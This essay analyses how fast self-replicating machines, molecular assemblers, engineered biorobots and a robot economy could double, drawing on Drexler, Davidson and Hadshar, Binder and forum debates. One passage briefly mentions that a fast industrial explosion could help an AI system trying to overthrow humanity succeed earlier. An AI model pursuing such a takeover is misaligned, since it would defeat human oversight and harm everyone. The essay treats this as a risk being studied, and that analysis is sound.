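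*If Anyone Builds It* describes the hourly doubling attributed to *Nanosystems* as conservative, because Drexler chose designs he could analyse with the methods of the time over designs that would perform best. That is a reasonable simplification for judging whether something is possible. But the caution applies only to the parts he analysed, so leaving out a necessary part or a source of errors would still make the estimated doubling too fast.

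Freitas and Merkle used a replication time of about 1,000 seconds to argue that molecular replicators would be a better investment than large ones. They wrote that a millionfold expansion would take 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days. But that expansion takes 20 doublings of 1,000 seconds each, so the total should be 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

They were less optimistic about an assembler they had designed. On their chart of replication time against mass, it would need to work at least 1,000 times faster to match an organism of its size, but it would still copy itself at least ten times faster than ordinary large machinery. They nevertheless thought that molecular replicators could eventually be 10 to 100 times "more efficient" than organisms of the same size, though they would use more power per kilogram. Their design and their expectation for future ones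 therefore differ by a factor of at least 10,000, so one can conclude little from size alone.

### The dispute over whether anyone could build them

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he raised two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a reaction, he argued, an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site, and there would be no room for so many arms. The atoms would also stick to the arms and could not be released.

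Drexler replied that he had never proposed an arm for every atom. His machines would carry reactive molecules to the right place and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes do something similar without fingers. They continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but said that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. He asked what chemistry would let a machine make steel or silicon that way. Drexler answered that rigid machines could guide reactions without water or enzymes.

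Ribosomes build large molecules to order, which disproves the general claim that no molecular machine can. They don't settle Smalley's narrower question, because they make only protein, by repeating one reaction among molecules that drift to them through water. Drexler needed a set of reliable reactions that would work on solid surfaces. Calculations exist for some of these reactions, but they don't show that an arm could perform a billion in a row.

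In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the subject at Congress's request in *A Matter of Size*. Its committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but thought nobody could yet reliably predict their energy efficiency or the speed and error rates that a doubling time depends on. It also thought nobody could reliably predict which research would lead to them, and it recommended experiments that could test the theory.

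Freitas and Merkle began working on the experimental problem in the early 2000s as leading members of the Nanofactory Collaboration. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review, reports that the group wanted to build an assembler through diamondoid mechanosynthesis, making diamond-like structures by mechanically moving atoms or molecules to where they should bond. The review warns that physical laws have very different effects at this scale, and that some of the resulting obstacles may be impossible to overcome in practice.

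Physicists have moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope since IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. This shows that they can position atoms, but it is little evidence that they can manufacture with them. At one atom a minute, assembling Drexler's billion-atom replicator would take about 1,900 years. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It* described large engineering challenges, especially making tools small and precise enough, and in 2026 *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* set atomically precise manufacturing aside as speculative. Nobody has shown a machine of this kind that can make its own parts.

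The supplement proposes starting with ribosomes. Engineers could use them to make proteins that catalyse the formation of other materials, as the body does when it makes bone, and then use those materials to build stronger and more precise tools. Evolution would probably have missed this route, since a half-finished arm is useless and natural selection favours only changes that help immediately. The same difficulty may explain why, by the supplement's count, freely rotating wheels evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale.

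This is a good reason to think that many possible machines have never evolved, but it isn't direct evidence that those machines would copy themselves faster. The supplement's example of better performance is an artificial blood cell that Freitas designed on paper, which would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells. Its advantage comes from a strong pressure tank, which may be harder to make than a soft cell.

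The forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this a weakness, and it does make proteins less strong. But weak forces also let a protein fold into shape by itself within a cell, while a diamond machine would have to form each strong bond through a controlled reaction. Mehta and Kondev's estimate of the fastest replicator depended heavily on the energy barrier of each reaction, so a stronger machine could also replicate more slowly unless its chemistry kept those barriers low.

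### Bonds, air and sunlight

A molecular replicator still needs energy to make its material. Burning a kilogram of carbon to carbon dioxide releases about 33 MJ, so any machine needs at least about that much energy to make a kilogram of solid carbon from the carbon dioxide in air. This is more than the minimum for a kilogram of aluminium.

A machine would need at least 9 kilowatts per kilogram to make its own mass from air in an hour, and at least 33 to do it in 1,000 seconds. Bacteria in rich broth put nearly 6 kilowatts per kilogram of dry mass into growth, so such values are possible for something very small, but the machine would still need a source of energy.

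Sunlight could supply enough power for hourly doubling only to a very thin layer. Suppose a film of replicators turned average sunlight into 40 watts of useful power per square metre, like Binder's solar film, and wasted none of it. In an hour it could make about 4.4 grams of diamond per square metre, a layer about 1.2 micrometres thick, so a film of that thickness could make its own mass in that time. A film one millimetre thick would take more than a month.

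It would also need carbon. A cubic metre of air contains only about 0.2 grams, so each square metre of the thin film would have to extract all the carbon dioxide from more than 20 cubic metres of air every hour. The atmosphere holds about 0.9 trillion tonnes of carbon, less than the mass of everything people have built, so an industry made of carbon from the air would need more from the oceans or rock before it matched the present one in mass. *If Anyone Builds It* is right that sunlight and air could feed a replicator, but doubling every hour on them requires thin films, strong airflow and plenty of room.

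### A pile of small machines is a large machine

Replicators that used concentrated food or electricity could grow faster than sunlight allows, but they would still have to shed their waste heat. The forum commenter who sorted feedstocks into three tiers argued that small size stops helping machines shed heat once they pile up. Heat from the middle has to pass through the outer machines, so the pile cools like a single object of its size.

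The effect is easy to calculate for a cube. The heat that has to leave through each square metre of its surface is

F = qρL / 6

where q is the heat released per kilogram, ρ is the density, L is the width of the cube and 6 is its number of sides. Suppose replicators with a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre make their own mass every hour and waste 10 MJ for each kilogram they build (round numbers chosen for illustration). Each kilogram then releases 2.8 kilowatts. A single replicator one micrometre wide has to shed only about 1 watt per square metre of surface. A pile one centimetre wide has to shed about 9 kilowatts per square metre, roughly nine times the strength of midday sunlight, and a pile one metre wide 930 kilowatts. If the largest pile could lose heat only by glowing, its surface would have to reach more than 1,700 °C.

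If the cooling system could remove 10 kilowatts per square metre, the metre-wide pile would have to work 93 times more slowly and would need almost four days to make its own mass. Coolant or a flatter layout would help, but the commenter pointed out that ordinary machines can use those too. Small machines therefore have an advantage in shedding heat mainly when they stay apart.

The commenter also argued that crowding would matter early, because everything people have built would form a layer centimetres thick if spread evenly over the Earth. That estimate is about ten times too high. The 1.1 trillion tonnes people have built come to about 2 kilograms per square metre, or roughly a millimetre of concrete. Crowding becomes a serious problem inside a dense factory long before it does for the planet.

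Heat also limits how fast replicators could multiply on Earth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that replicators would need about 20 months to convert the world's living matter while warming the Earth by only about 4 °C, and that faster conversion would release more heat. A rough check gives a similar scale. Processing a trillion tonnes at 100 MJ per kilogram over 20 months would release heat at about 1,900 terawatts, which is about 100 times the power people use now, or nearly 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

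This heat limit restricts the replicators' total activity, not how fast a small population can double. A gram of them could double every hour without noticeably warming anything. The limit would take effect only near the end of the expansion, and it would be looser for machines powered by sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway.

### Days or weeks for a nanotechnological economy

At the end of Part 4, Binder concludes that advanced nanotechnology "does not escape the physics either". He expects molecular machines to take weeks to double if they have to store power and send it over long distances. Machines that used their power where they collected it might double in days.

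Binder's other figures suggest that weeks is a cautious estimate for the long-distance case. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, his system could double in just under four days with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, or about two days with batteries and no long lines. These times include processing delays but not the factories. Factories add much of the remaining time in his main design, but they would add little if molecular machinery could make its own mass in an hour. Perfect energy efficiency is out of reach, though, and fast machines usually waste more energy than slow ones. Molecular machinery might also replace aluminium cables and steel towers with lighter carbon ones, a change his figures do not cover.

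An economy that used power only where it was collected could not run data centres or steelworks, which need power from an area much larger than themselves. But an economy could grow its collectors locally and build power lines only where it needed them, so its doubling time would depend on what its owners wanted it to make.

### Ten billion bodies in 100 days

A commenter on Forethought's note argued that engineered animals might arrive before molecular assemblers and avoid some of the doubts about assemblers, since biology already works. AI systems would design the DNA of small organisms resembling fruit flies, which would multiply on cheap feed. The "flies" would then gather and merge into large bodies through a process like the metamorphosis of a maggot into a fly. These biorobots would build conventional mines, power stations and chip plants.

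The example goes from 1,000 flies of 1 milligram each (one gram in total) to 10 billion bodies of 100 kilograms each (a billion tonnes). This 10¹⁵-fold increase takes 49.8 doublings, or just under 100 days at two days per doubling, so the arithmetic is correct. The merging would take further weeks. With the four-day doubling time from the measured life table of *D. melanogaster*, growth alone would take about 200 days.

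A limited food supply would slow the last few doublings. Another participant thought raw material would be easy to find, since farmers produce about a billion tonnes of rice straw a year. Real fruit flies cannot digest straw, but suppose these could, and turned all of it into their own bodies, which are one third dry matter. They would outgrow the daily supply after about 89 days, at only about 2 per cent of the final mass. The rest would take almost four more months, for a total of about seven. With a year's straw stored in advance, the flies could keep to the original schedule.

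Most of the debate concerned whether anyone could design such an organism. One critic thought it would take a superintelligence with a very deep understanding of biology, which would make the industrial explosion irrelevant. The proposer replied that AI systems of roughly human ability might manage it if they ran fast enough to do the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of research on biological simulation. The critic doubted this, because building the simulator would require the same deep understanding of biology, and the number of possible designs grows exponentially with their complexity.

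Another critic objected that testing is slow. A programmer can find a fault in software, correct it and run the new version within hours, but an organism may live for weeks or months before a fault appears. Development speed therefore depends on the time from starting a biorobot to seeing it do useful work, however fast the flies breed. The proposer replied that accurate simulations would find most faults sooner, and that experiments would serve mainly to correct the simulations.

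The critic compared this to training a weather model on British data and expecting it to forecast American weather well enough to make money. More years of work on the same data would help, but perhaps not enough. The proposer thought the comparison unfair because a biological simulation could also use the basic laws of chemistry and physics. But nobody has yet used those laws to predict how a new animal would develop from its DNA. The testing objection seems the stronger of the two because it applies even to a very capable designer, unless the simulations are already good.

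Davidson's doubts were about metamorphosis and control. Metamorphosis rebuilds a single insect, but each 100-kilogram body would have to combine 100 million insects. Slime moulds are a modest precedent, as up to about 100,000 of their separate cells can crawl together to form a slug a few millimetres long. Merging whole animals, however, would mean breaking down 100 million guts, brains and skins and arranging the material into one working set of organs.

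Heat is a problem here too, as another participant noted. By the quarter-power rule, flies should use about 100 times as much energy per kilogram as a 100-kilogram animal. If that animal gives off about 100 watts, 100 kilograms of flies might give off as much as 10 kilowatts, though cool-bodied insects would produce less. The cells would have to slow down as they merged.

Davidson also asked whether the flies could learn to take instructions. Supporters suggested that AI systems could control them remotely, perhaps through microwave antennae in their bodies. A 2025 *PNAS* paper on “fly microbots” from the Rayshubskiy lab at Harvard's Rowland Institute reports that researchers can already guide real fruit flies precisely by triggering their navigational reflexes. This currently requires external cameras or projectors, but the team is exploring tiny backpacks that would deliver the signals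 instead.

This partly answers Davidson, since a fly does not have to understand an instruction to follow it. Getting an insect to assemble a motor is still much harder than steering it along a path. The final stock would also contain a billion billion flies, too many to direct one by one. But the proposal needs detailed control only over the 10 billion large bodies, so the flies would mostly need to eat, breed and gather on cue.

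Davidson agreed that an economy might skip ordinary robots and go straight to molecular machines or advanced small-scale biotechnology, and that his third stage should include both. But even if all the biology worked, the two-day doubling time would apply only to the supply of workers. Ten billion biorobots would still need machine tools, smelters and chip plants, and Binder's tables suggest that today's industry would take about a year to double even with free labour. The proposer hoped to avoid part of this problem by growing computers biologically too, but that would require a second invention at least as hard as the first.

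### Frog cells that assemble copies

Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described the closest experiment so far in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021). They took skin-forming cells from African clawed frog embryos and let them stick together into balls of about 3,000 cells, known as xenobots. The cells grow tiny beating hairs that drive the balls through water.

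The team put a dozen of these balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls moved around, they pushed the cells into heaps. Heaps of at least about 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming balls. When the researchers moved the new balls into a dish of fresh cells, some made heaps of their own.

The balls copied themselves by pushing material together, which no known plant or animal does. But the offspring were usually smaller than their parents, and the process soon died out. The team then searched for better shapes in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best. The search produced a ball with a wedge missing, like an open mouth, which gathered larger heaps and kept the process going for a few more rounds.

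Xenobots therefore have no sustained doubling time. They do not feed or make new cells, and they live on the yolk that each cell inherited from the egg. People supplied every loose cell, just as they supplied the modules for the Columbia robots. The cells came from frogs, so the hard part of building them was already done. The design program also had a much easier task than the one in the biorobot proposal, since it chose only the shape of a cluster and left the DNA unchanged.

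## What the speed limit changes about takeoff

Biological doubling times could at most show how short a machine's doubling time might eventually become. How quickly machines transform an economy also depends on how long their first doubling takes and how fast later doublings shorten. If the early doublings are slow, the economy could grow for years before a limit of days or weeks made any difference.

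Davidson and Hadshar cared about this speed because a fast industrial explosion could soon give a country that leads in AI and robotics a decisive military advantage, and could let an AI system trying to overthrow humanity succeed earlier. Faster industrial growth would also supply more energy and computer chips, which would speed up AI development.

### Robot production in 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the stock would double in about eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026).

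Humanoid robots are still rare. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* puts worldwide sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000 in 2025, the first year the federation counted them. Many buyers wanted them to produce training data for AI models, and carmakers testing them usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If both are yearly totals, deliveries would double about every 13 months.

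This is close to the one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar estimated for self-replicating robots, but people and existing factories would make these humanoids, and the mines and power stations that supply them would hardly have to grow. At 100 kilograms each, 1.2 million robots would weigh 120,000 tonnes, while steelmakers produce well over a billion tonnes a year. Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Robots could double that fast long before the economy as a whole could.

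### The first doubling could take about four years

Davidson and Hadshar expected output to grow even before robots replaced manual workers. AI systems could watch workers through phone cameras and sensors, advise them from moment to moment, and plan the work of whole firms. They estimated that this might make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might also double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, or a little over three doublings, within a few years.

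One commenter on the forum version thought this estimate might be far too low, because the best workers could be much further above average than Davidson and Hadshar assumed. But it seems too high for heavy industry. Better advice would not let a crew melt ten times as much steel in a furnace that already runs day and night, so output would soon depend on building more furnaces.

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to convert today's economy into one that grows as fast as possible. He starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. The time this takes is

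T = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

where g is the automated sector's own growth rate, k is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of GDP invested. If investors put in 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on new physical capital, the economy doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Cutting investment to less than a hundredth therefore little more than doubles the time, because the automated sector soon pays for most of its own growth.

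Binder then models 71 industries separately and keeps people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Energy production grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. He uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

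| Assumptions | Utilities double | Quadruple | Reach eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computers cost money, present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computers cost money, plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times apply only if new plants start operating immediately. With realistic construction delays, the 2.4 years becomes about four. If the economy also invests only half its output and new capital takes six months to start operating, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. Tearing down houses, shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of these buildings and few of their parts would be useful in a factory.

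Binder expects the boom to make physical goods more expensive at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Robot numbers would grow from almost nothing to about 20 million around the fourth year. For comparison, he cites an Epoch AI study finding that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. That is 4 to 12 times Bank of America's forecast.

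The four-year figure could be too short or too long. Binder's model starts with full automation and investors who respond at once, whereas real builders would need time to learn how to use robots. But companies may have already built many more machine factories and data centres by the time AI can do all human work.

### How quickly the doubling time might shrink

Davidson and Hadshar expected later doublings to be faster because manufacturers learn from experience. An experience curve describes how much the cost of a product falls each time its cumulative production doubles. If the cost of robots and everything needed to make them fell by half, the same factories could make twice as many robots, which would double the growth rate and halve the doubling time.

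They had no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected estimates for other products:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gave no raw data | 1 |

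They concluded from these that robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The estimates for the whole economy, agriculture and chips are based on cumulative research spending instead of units made. Using them for robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

A more serious difficulty is that experience curves measure cost, and much of the cost of making things has been wages. Manufacturers can cut costs by replacing workers with machines, but this doesn't help machines copy themselves faster. It may even have slowed copying, since Binder's free-labour growth rate for American industry has more than halved since 1947, while experience made goods cheaper.

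Companies would presumably learn different things if they aimed for fast replication, so this history doesn't rule out a shorter doubling time. But we can't work out how quickly it would shrink from past costs alone. The energy needed to make iron and aluminium can't fall much further, so most of the gain would have to come from lighter machines that work faster.

### Why an experience curve has no floor

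Someone might object that Earth would run out of room for robots long before their doubling time fell to days. Davidson and Hadshar answered with a rough calculation:

- About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5 per cent of that powered robots, they would have 10¹⁶ watts.
- A human body uses about 100 watts. Robots that were equally efficient could number 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.
- Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number could grow by a factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

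They then applied three experience curves to a starting doubling time of one year. By the time robots reach the limit, the doubling time falls to about six days if costs halve every five doublings, about nine hours if they halve every three, and a thirtieth of a second if they halve with every doubling.

An experience curve is a pattern in past data with no built-in floor. Extended far enough, it implies that a robot factory could copy itself in a thirtieth of a second, which nobody believes. Any lower limit on the doubling time has to come from physics or engineering. Davidson and Hadshar based theirs on how fast flies and rats multiply.

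A hundred trillion robots also seems an unrealistic endpoint. There would be one for every 1.5 square metres of land, and at 100 kilograms each they would weigh ten trillion tonnes in total, about nine times as much as everything people have built.

Industry as a whole has room for far fewer doublings. The 10¹⁶ watts in the calculation is about 550 times the power people now use, which allows only about nine doublings of the energy supply. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as today, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Solar power in space could supply a billion times more than that, which would allow another 30 doublings.

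Humanoids can double many more times than power stations because they start from almost nothing. Manufacturers have been learning to build smelters and power stations for more than a century, so doubling that experience would take an enormous amount of new production. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged that if some kind of equipment improved more slowly than robots, it could slow everything down.

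### How much the floor adds to a billionfold expansion

To illustrate how much a biological speed limit would matter, suppose the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. This is not a forecast by any of the researchers mentioned. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, take 6.0 years.

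If no doubling can take less than a week, slightly longer than the doubling time measured in fruit fly populations, the total rises to 6.1 years. With a minimum of six weeks, the textbook figure for rats, it rises to 7.7 years.

| First doubling | Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | No floor | One-week floor | Six-week floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
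| 1 year | 3 | 6.0 years | 6.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 year | 5 | 9.8 years | 9.8 years | 10.5 years |
| 2 years | 3 | 12.0 years | 12.1 years | 13.4 years |

Starting with a doubling time of two years instead of one adds about six years to the total, while using the rat's doubling time as the floor instead of the fly's adds a little over a year and a half. The floor matters so little because the early doublings take up most of the time. Without a floor, the last 18 of the 30 doublings would take less than five months. If Binder's solar power system, which takes 16 days to double, set the floor, the total would be 6.5 years, slightly longer than with the fly.

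On Earth, the floor on doubling time might never matter. The economy in the second row would take 5.6 years to double 12 times, which is more doublings than the energy supply allows, and the twelfth would still take six and a half weeks. It would run out of sunlight before it could double as fast as a rat population. The floor would matter on Earth only if learning were much faster. If the doubling time halved with every doubling, nine doublings would take 2.0 years without a floor and about 2.5 years with the rat's doubling time as the floor.

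The calculation treats the whole economy as improving at a single rate, and it leaves out the slow conversion in Binder's model. If the first doubling took four years and the second took two, as he estimates, an even larger share of the total time would pass before any floor applied.

### Would a superintelligence learn faster?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected a somewhat faster industrial explosion than Davidson did. In the forum discussion, he questioned whether experience curves drawn from human industry would apply to AI systems far more intelligent than people. He thought such systems would need fewer doublings to halve a cost because they could learn more from each experiment.

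Davidson replied that this would produce a single jump, and the curve would then be as steep as before. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, the doubling time might reach one month with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. Later doublings would bring the same gains as they would for people.

Kokotajlo asked whether the same would be true of ten-year-olds who ran a robot company with their parents' money. If Davidson were right, they would need to make only ten times as many robots to match Tesla's quality and price. Davidson thought the children might never make a working robot at all. He suggested that people's progress might also level off where a superintelligence could continue.

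They also disagreed about whether the gap in learning could keep widening. Davidson found it odd that a superintelligence might start with ten times as much learning per unit and end with a thousand times as much. Kokotajlo answered that the gap widens whenever one side gets stuck. Modern engineers know the physics, he said, so they can build a rope bridge that holds a given weight on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed about a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that AI systems might find new methods of developing technology that were as great an improvement as the scientific method. This could look like one huge jump or a permanently steeper curve.

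The illustration suggests that even Davidson's version would matter a lot. If costs halved every three doublings, ten times as much experience would cut the doubling time by slightly more than half. If that gain applied from the start, the billionfold expansion would take 2.8 years instead of 6.0. With the rat's floor it would take 4.9 years, so the floor matters more as learning gets faster.

Kokotajlo's bridge is a good example of how intelligence can reduce the number of failures needed, but it is less clear that intelligence could shorten construction time as much, because even a brilliant engineer has to wait for the concrete to set and the furnace lining to warm up.

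### Going straight to a fast replicator

The minimum doubling time would almost entirely determine how long takeoff lasts if AI systems could design a fast molecular or biological replicator without first building a large robot economy, because there would be no slow early doublings. Thirty doublings would take 60 days at two days each, seven months at a week each, and about three and a half years at six weeks each.

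If the first batch of replicators weighed one gram, a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, would produce only about 1,000 tonnes. Matching the mass of everything people have built would take 60 doublings, which is about four months if each takes two days and seven years if each takes six weeks. A replicator that doubled as slowly as rats do would therefore have little advantage over ordinary robot factories, even if both appeared on the same day.

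One commenter thought that a superintelligent AI might need only a laboratory and a few days to start molecular manufacturing, in which case the rest of the analysis would hardly matter. Another replied that designing the machines for this without years of experiments might require enormous simulations, and that the AI might first have to build more computers using hired workers and clumsy robots. Davidson said that his note assumed plentiful AI labour only as capable as top human experts, so it does not rule out the faster route.

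Nobody has shown that such replicators are feasible, and the 60 days don't include the time needed to invent them. If that took ten years, the ordinary factories in the illustration would already have finished.

### How much output people would reinvest

The share of output that people reinvest, which Davidson warns is only about 20 per cent, affects the total far more than the choice between flies and rats. If reinvesting at that rate made every doubling take five times as long, the 6.0 years in the illustration would become 30.

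The slowdown could be even greater because some reinvestment only replaces worn-out equipment. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $80 of output a year, and $10 worth of machines wear out each year. If the owners reinvest all the output, the stock grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about a year. If they reinvest a fifth, they buy $16 of machines and lose $10, so the stock grows by only 6 per cent and takes nearly 12 years to double.

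Binder argues that the present reinvestment rate is a poor guide to future rates. Companies invest little today because more factories would be useless without more workers to run them. Robots would remove that limit, and firms and governments would want to keep up with their rivals. He estimates that if they reinvested half of output, the economy and consumption would both double every 20 months.

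For the first doubling, Binder finds the savings rate less important than Davidson's fivefold rule suggests. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, utilities take 2.4 years to double with no limit on savings, and still less than six years when people consume 80 per cent of GDP. Both figures leave out construction delays. Saving more than about 70 per cent would not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Binder says he has no good reason to trust any particular theory of how much people would save. An arms race could raise saving, while attractive new products or a fear that the world might end could lower it.

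### Regulation, finance and jobs that still need people

Binder thinks government regulation would also delay the expansion, but that stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China could gain a far larger industrial base. When two economies both double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that preventing such growth would generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible because the incentives are so strong.

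This argument makes a stronger case that one country cannot stop the expansion than that no group of countries could slow it. Only one or two firms make some of the specialised equipment that chip plants need, so the governments that control those firms could hold back everyone else for some years. A commenter who feared that industry would consume the rainforests suggested treaties limiting how much nature each country could convert. Davidson and Hadshar also allowed that people might choose not to expand beyond a certain point.

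Investors could lose confidence before the robots pay for themselves. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, models an AI boom in which optimistic beliefs hold up asset prices and help finance investment. The transition fails if investors learn the truth too soon, but if enough capital is already in place, prices fall while the capital remains and wages end up higher. Binder's simple model suggests that a failed boom would delay growth more than prevent it, provided some automated factories kept running and reinvesting, since even a little outside investment doubles the economy in about twelve years.

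Some tasks may still need people. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The calculation assumes that almost anyone could learn the remaining task, which is plausible for sorting parts but not for surgery. Binder argues that the growth he describes needs construction and factory workers, not doctors.

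### Economists who expect much slower growth

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. He cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder thinks this estimate is so low because it essentially assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 level. He adds that people closer to AI development tend to expect far more radical change.

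The two sides also measure different things. Binder forecasts physical output, such as tonnes of steel, and does not convert it into GDP. If machines made goods extremely cheap, those goods would count for less in GDP, and services that people still performed would count for more. Steel production could then double every year while GDP grew much more slowly.

The word "explosion" also causes some confusion. *Eureka all day long* describes a review of economic models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which found that even fully automated production would not bring a growth explosion. This is compatible with Davidson and Hadshar's view that the growth rate would keep rising only if robot technology improved, and would otherwise stay constant. A constant doubling time of one year would still be a dramatic change for an economy that now takes decades to double.

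Other sceptics doubt that anyone can forecast so far beyond past experience. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant argued that growth models omit many details that hardly matter at normal growth rates but might matter a great deal at much higher ones. Tamay Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated before, since economies now grow much faster than they did before the industrial revolution. The first argument is a good reason to distrust precise totals like those in the illustration, especially after the first few doublings. Binder's tables avoid part of the problem by counting the physical inputs each industry needs, though they too describe an economy that has never grown that fast.

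The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that an intelligence explosion is coming and will speed up science and technology, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude lower than those of explosive-growth theorists. So people who expect very capable AI can still disagree about how fast the economy would grow.

Energy use would rise and growth on Earth would eventually have to stop, but the available sunlight seems to leave room for about nine doublings first. Those doublings would transform the economy, making it about 500 times its present size. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues instead that explosive growth is impossible, because more efficient technology leads people to use more of it, which increases total energy use and waste. *Explosive growth from AI automation* objects that many arguments from physical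 limits omit how much growth those limits would allow.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of that review, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on 3 September 2026, seems right that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder's calculations assume that AI can already do all human work and that investors want to build robots. Binder writes that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.
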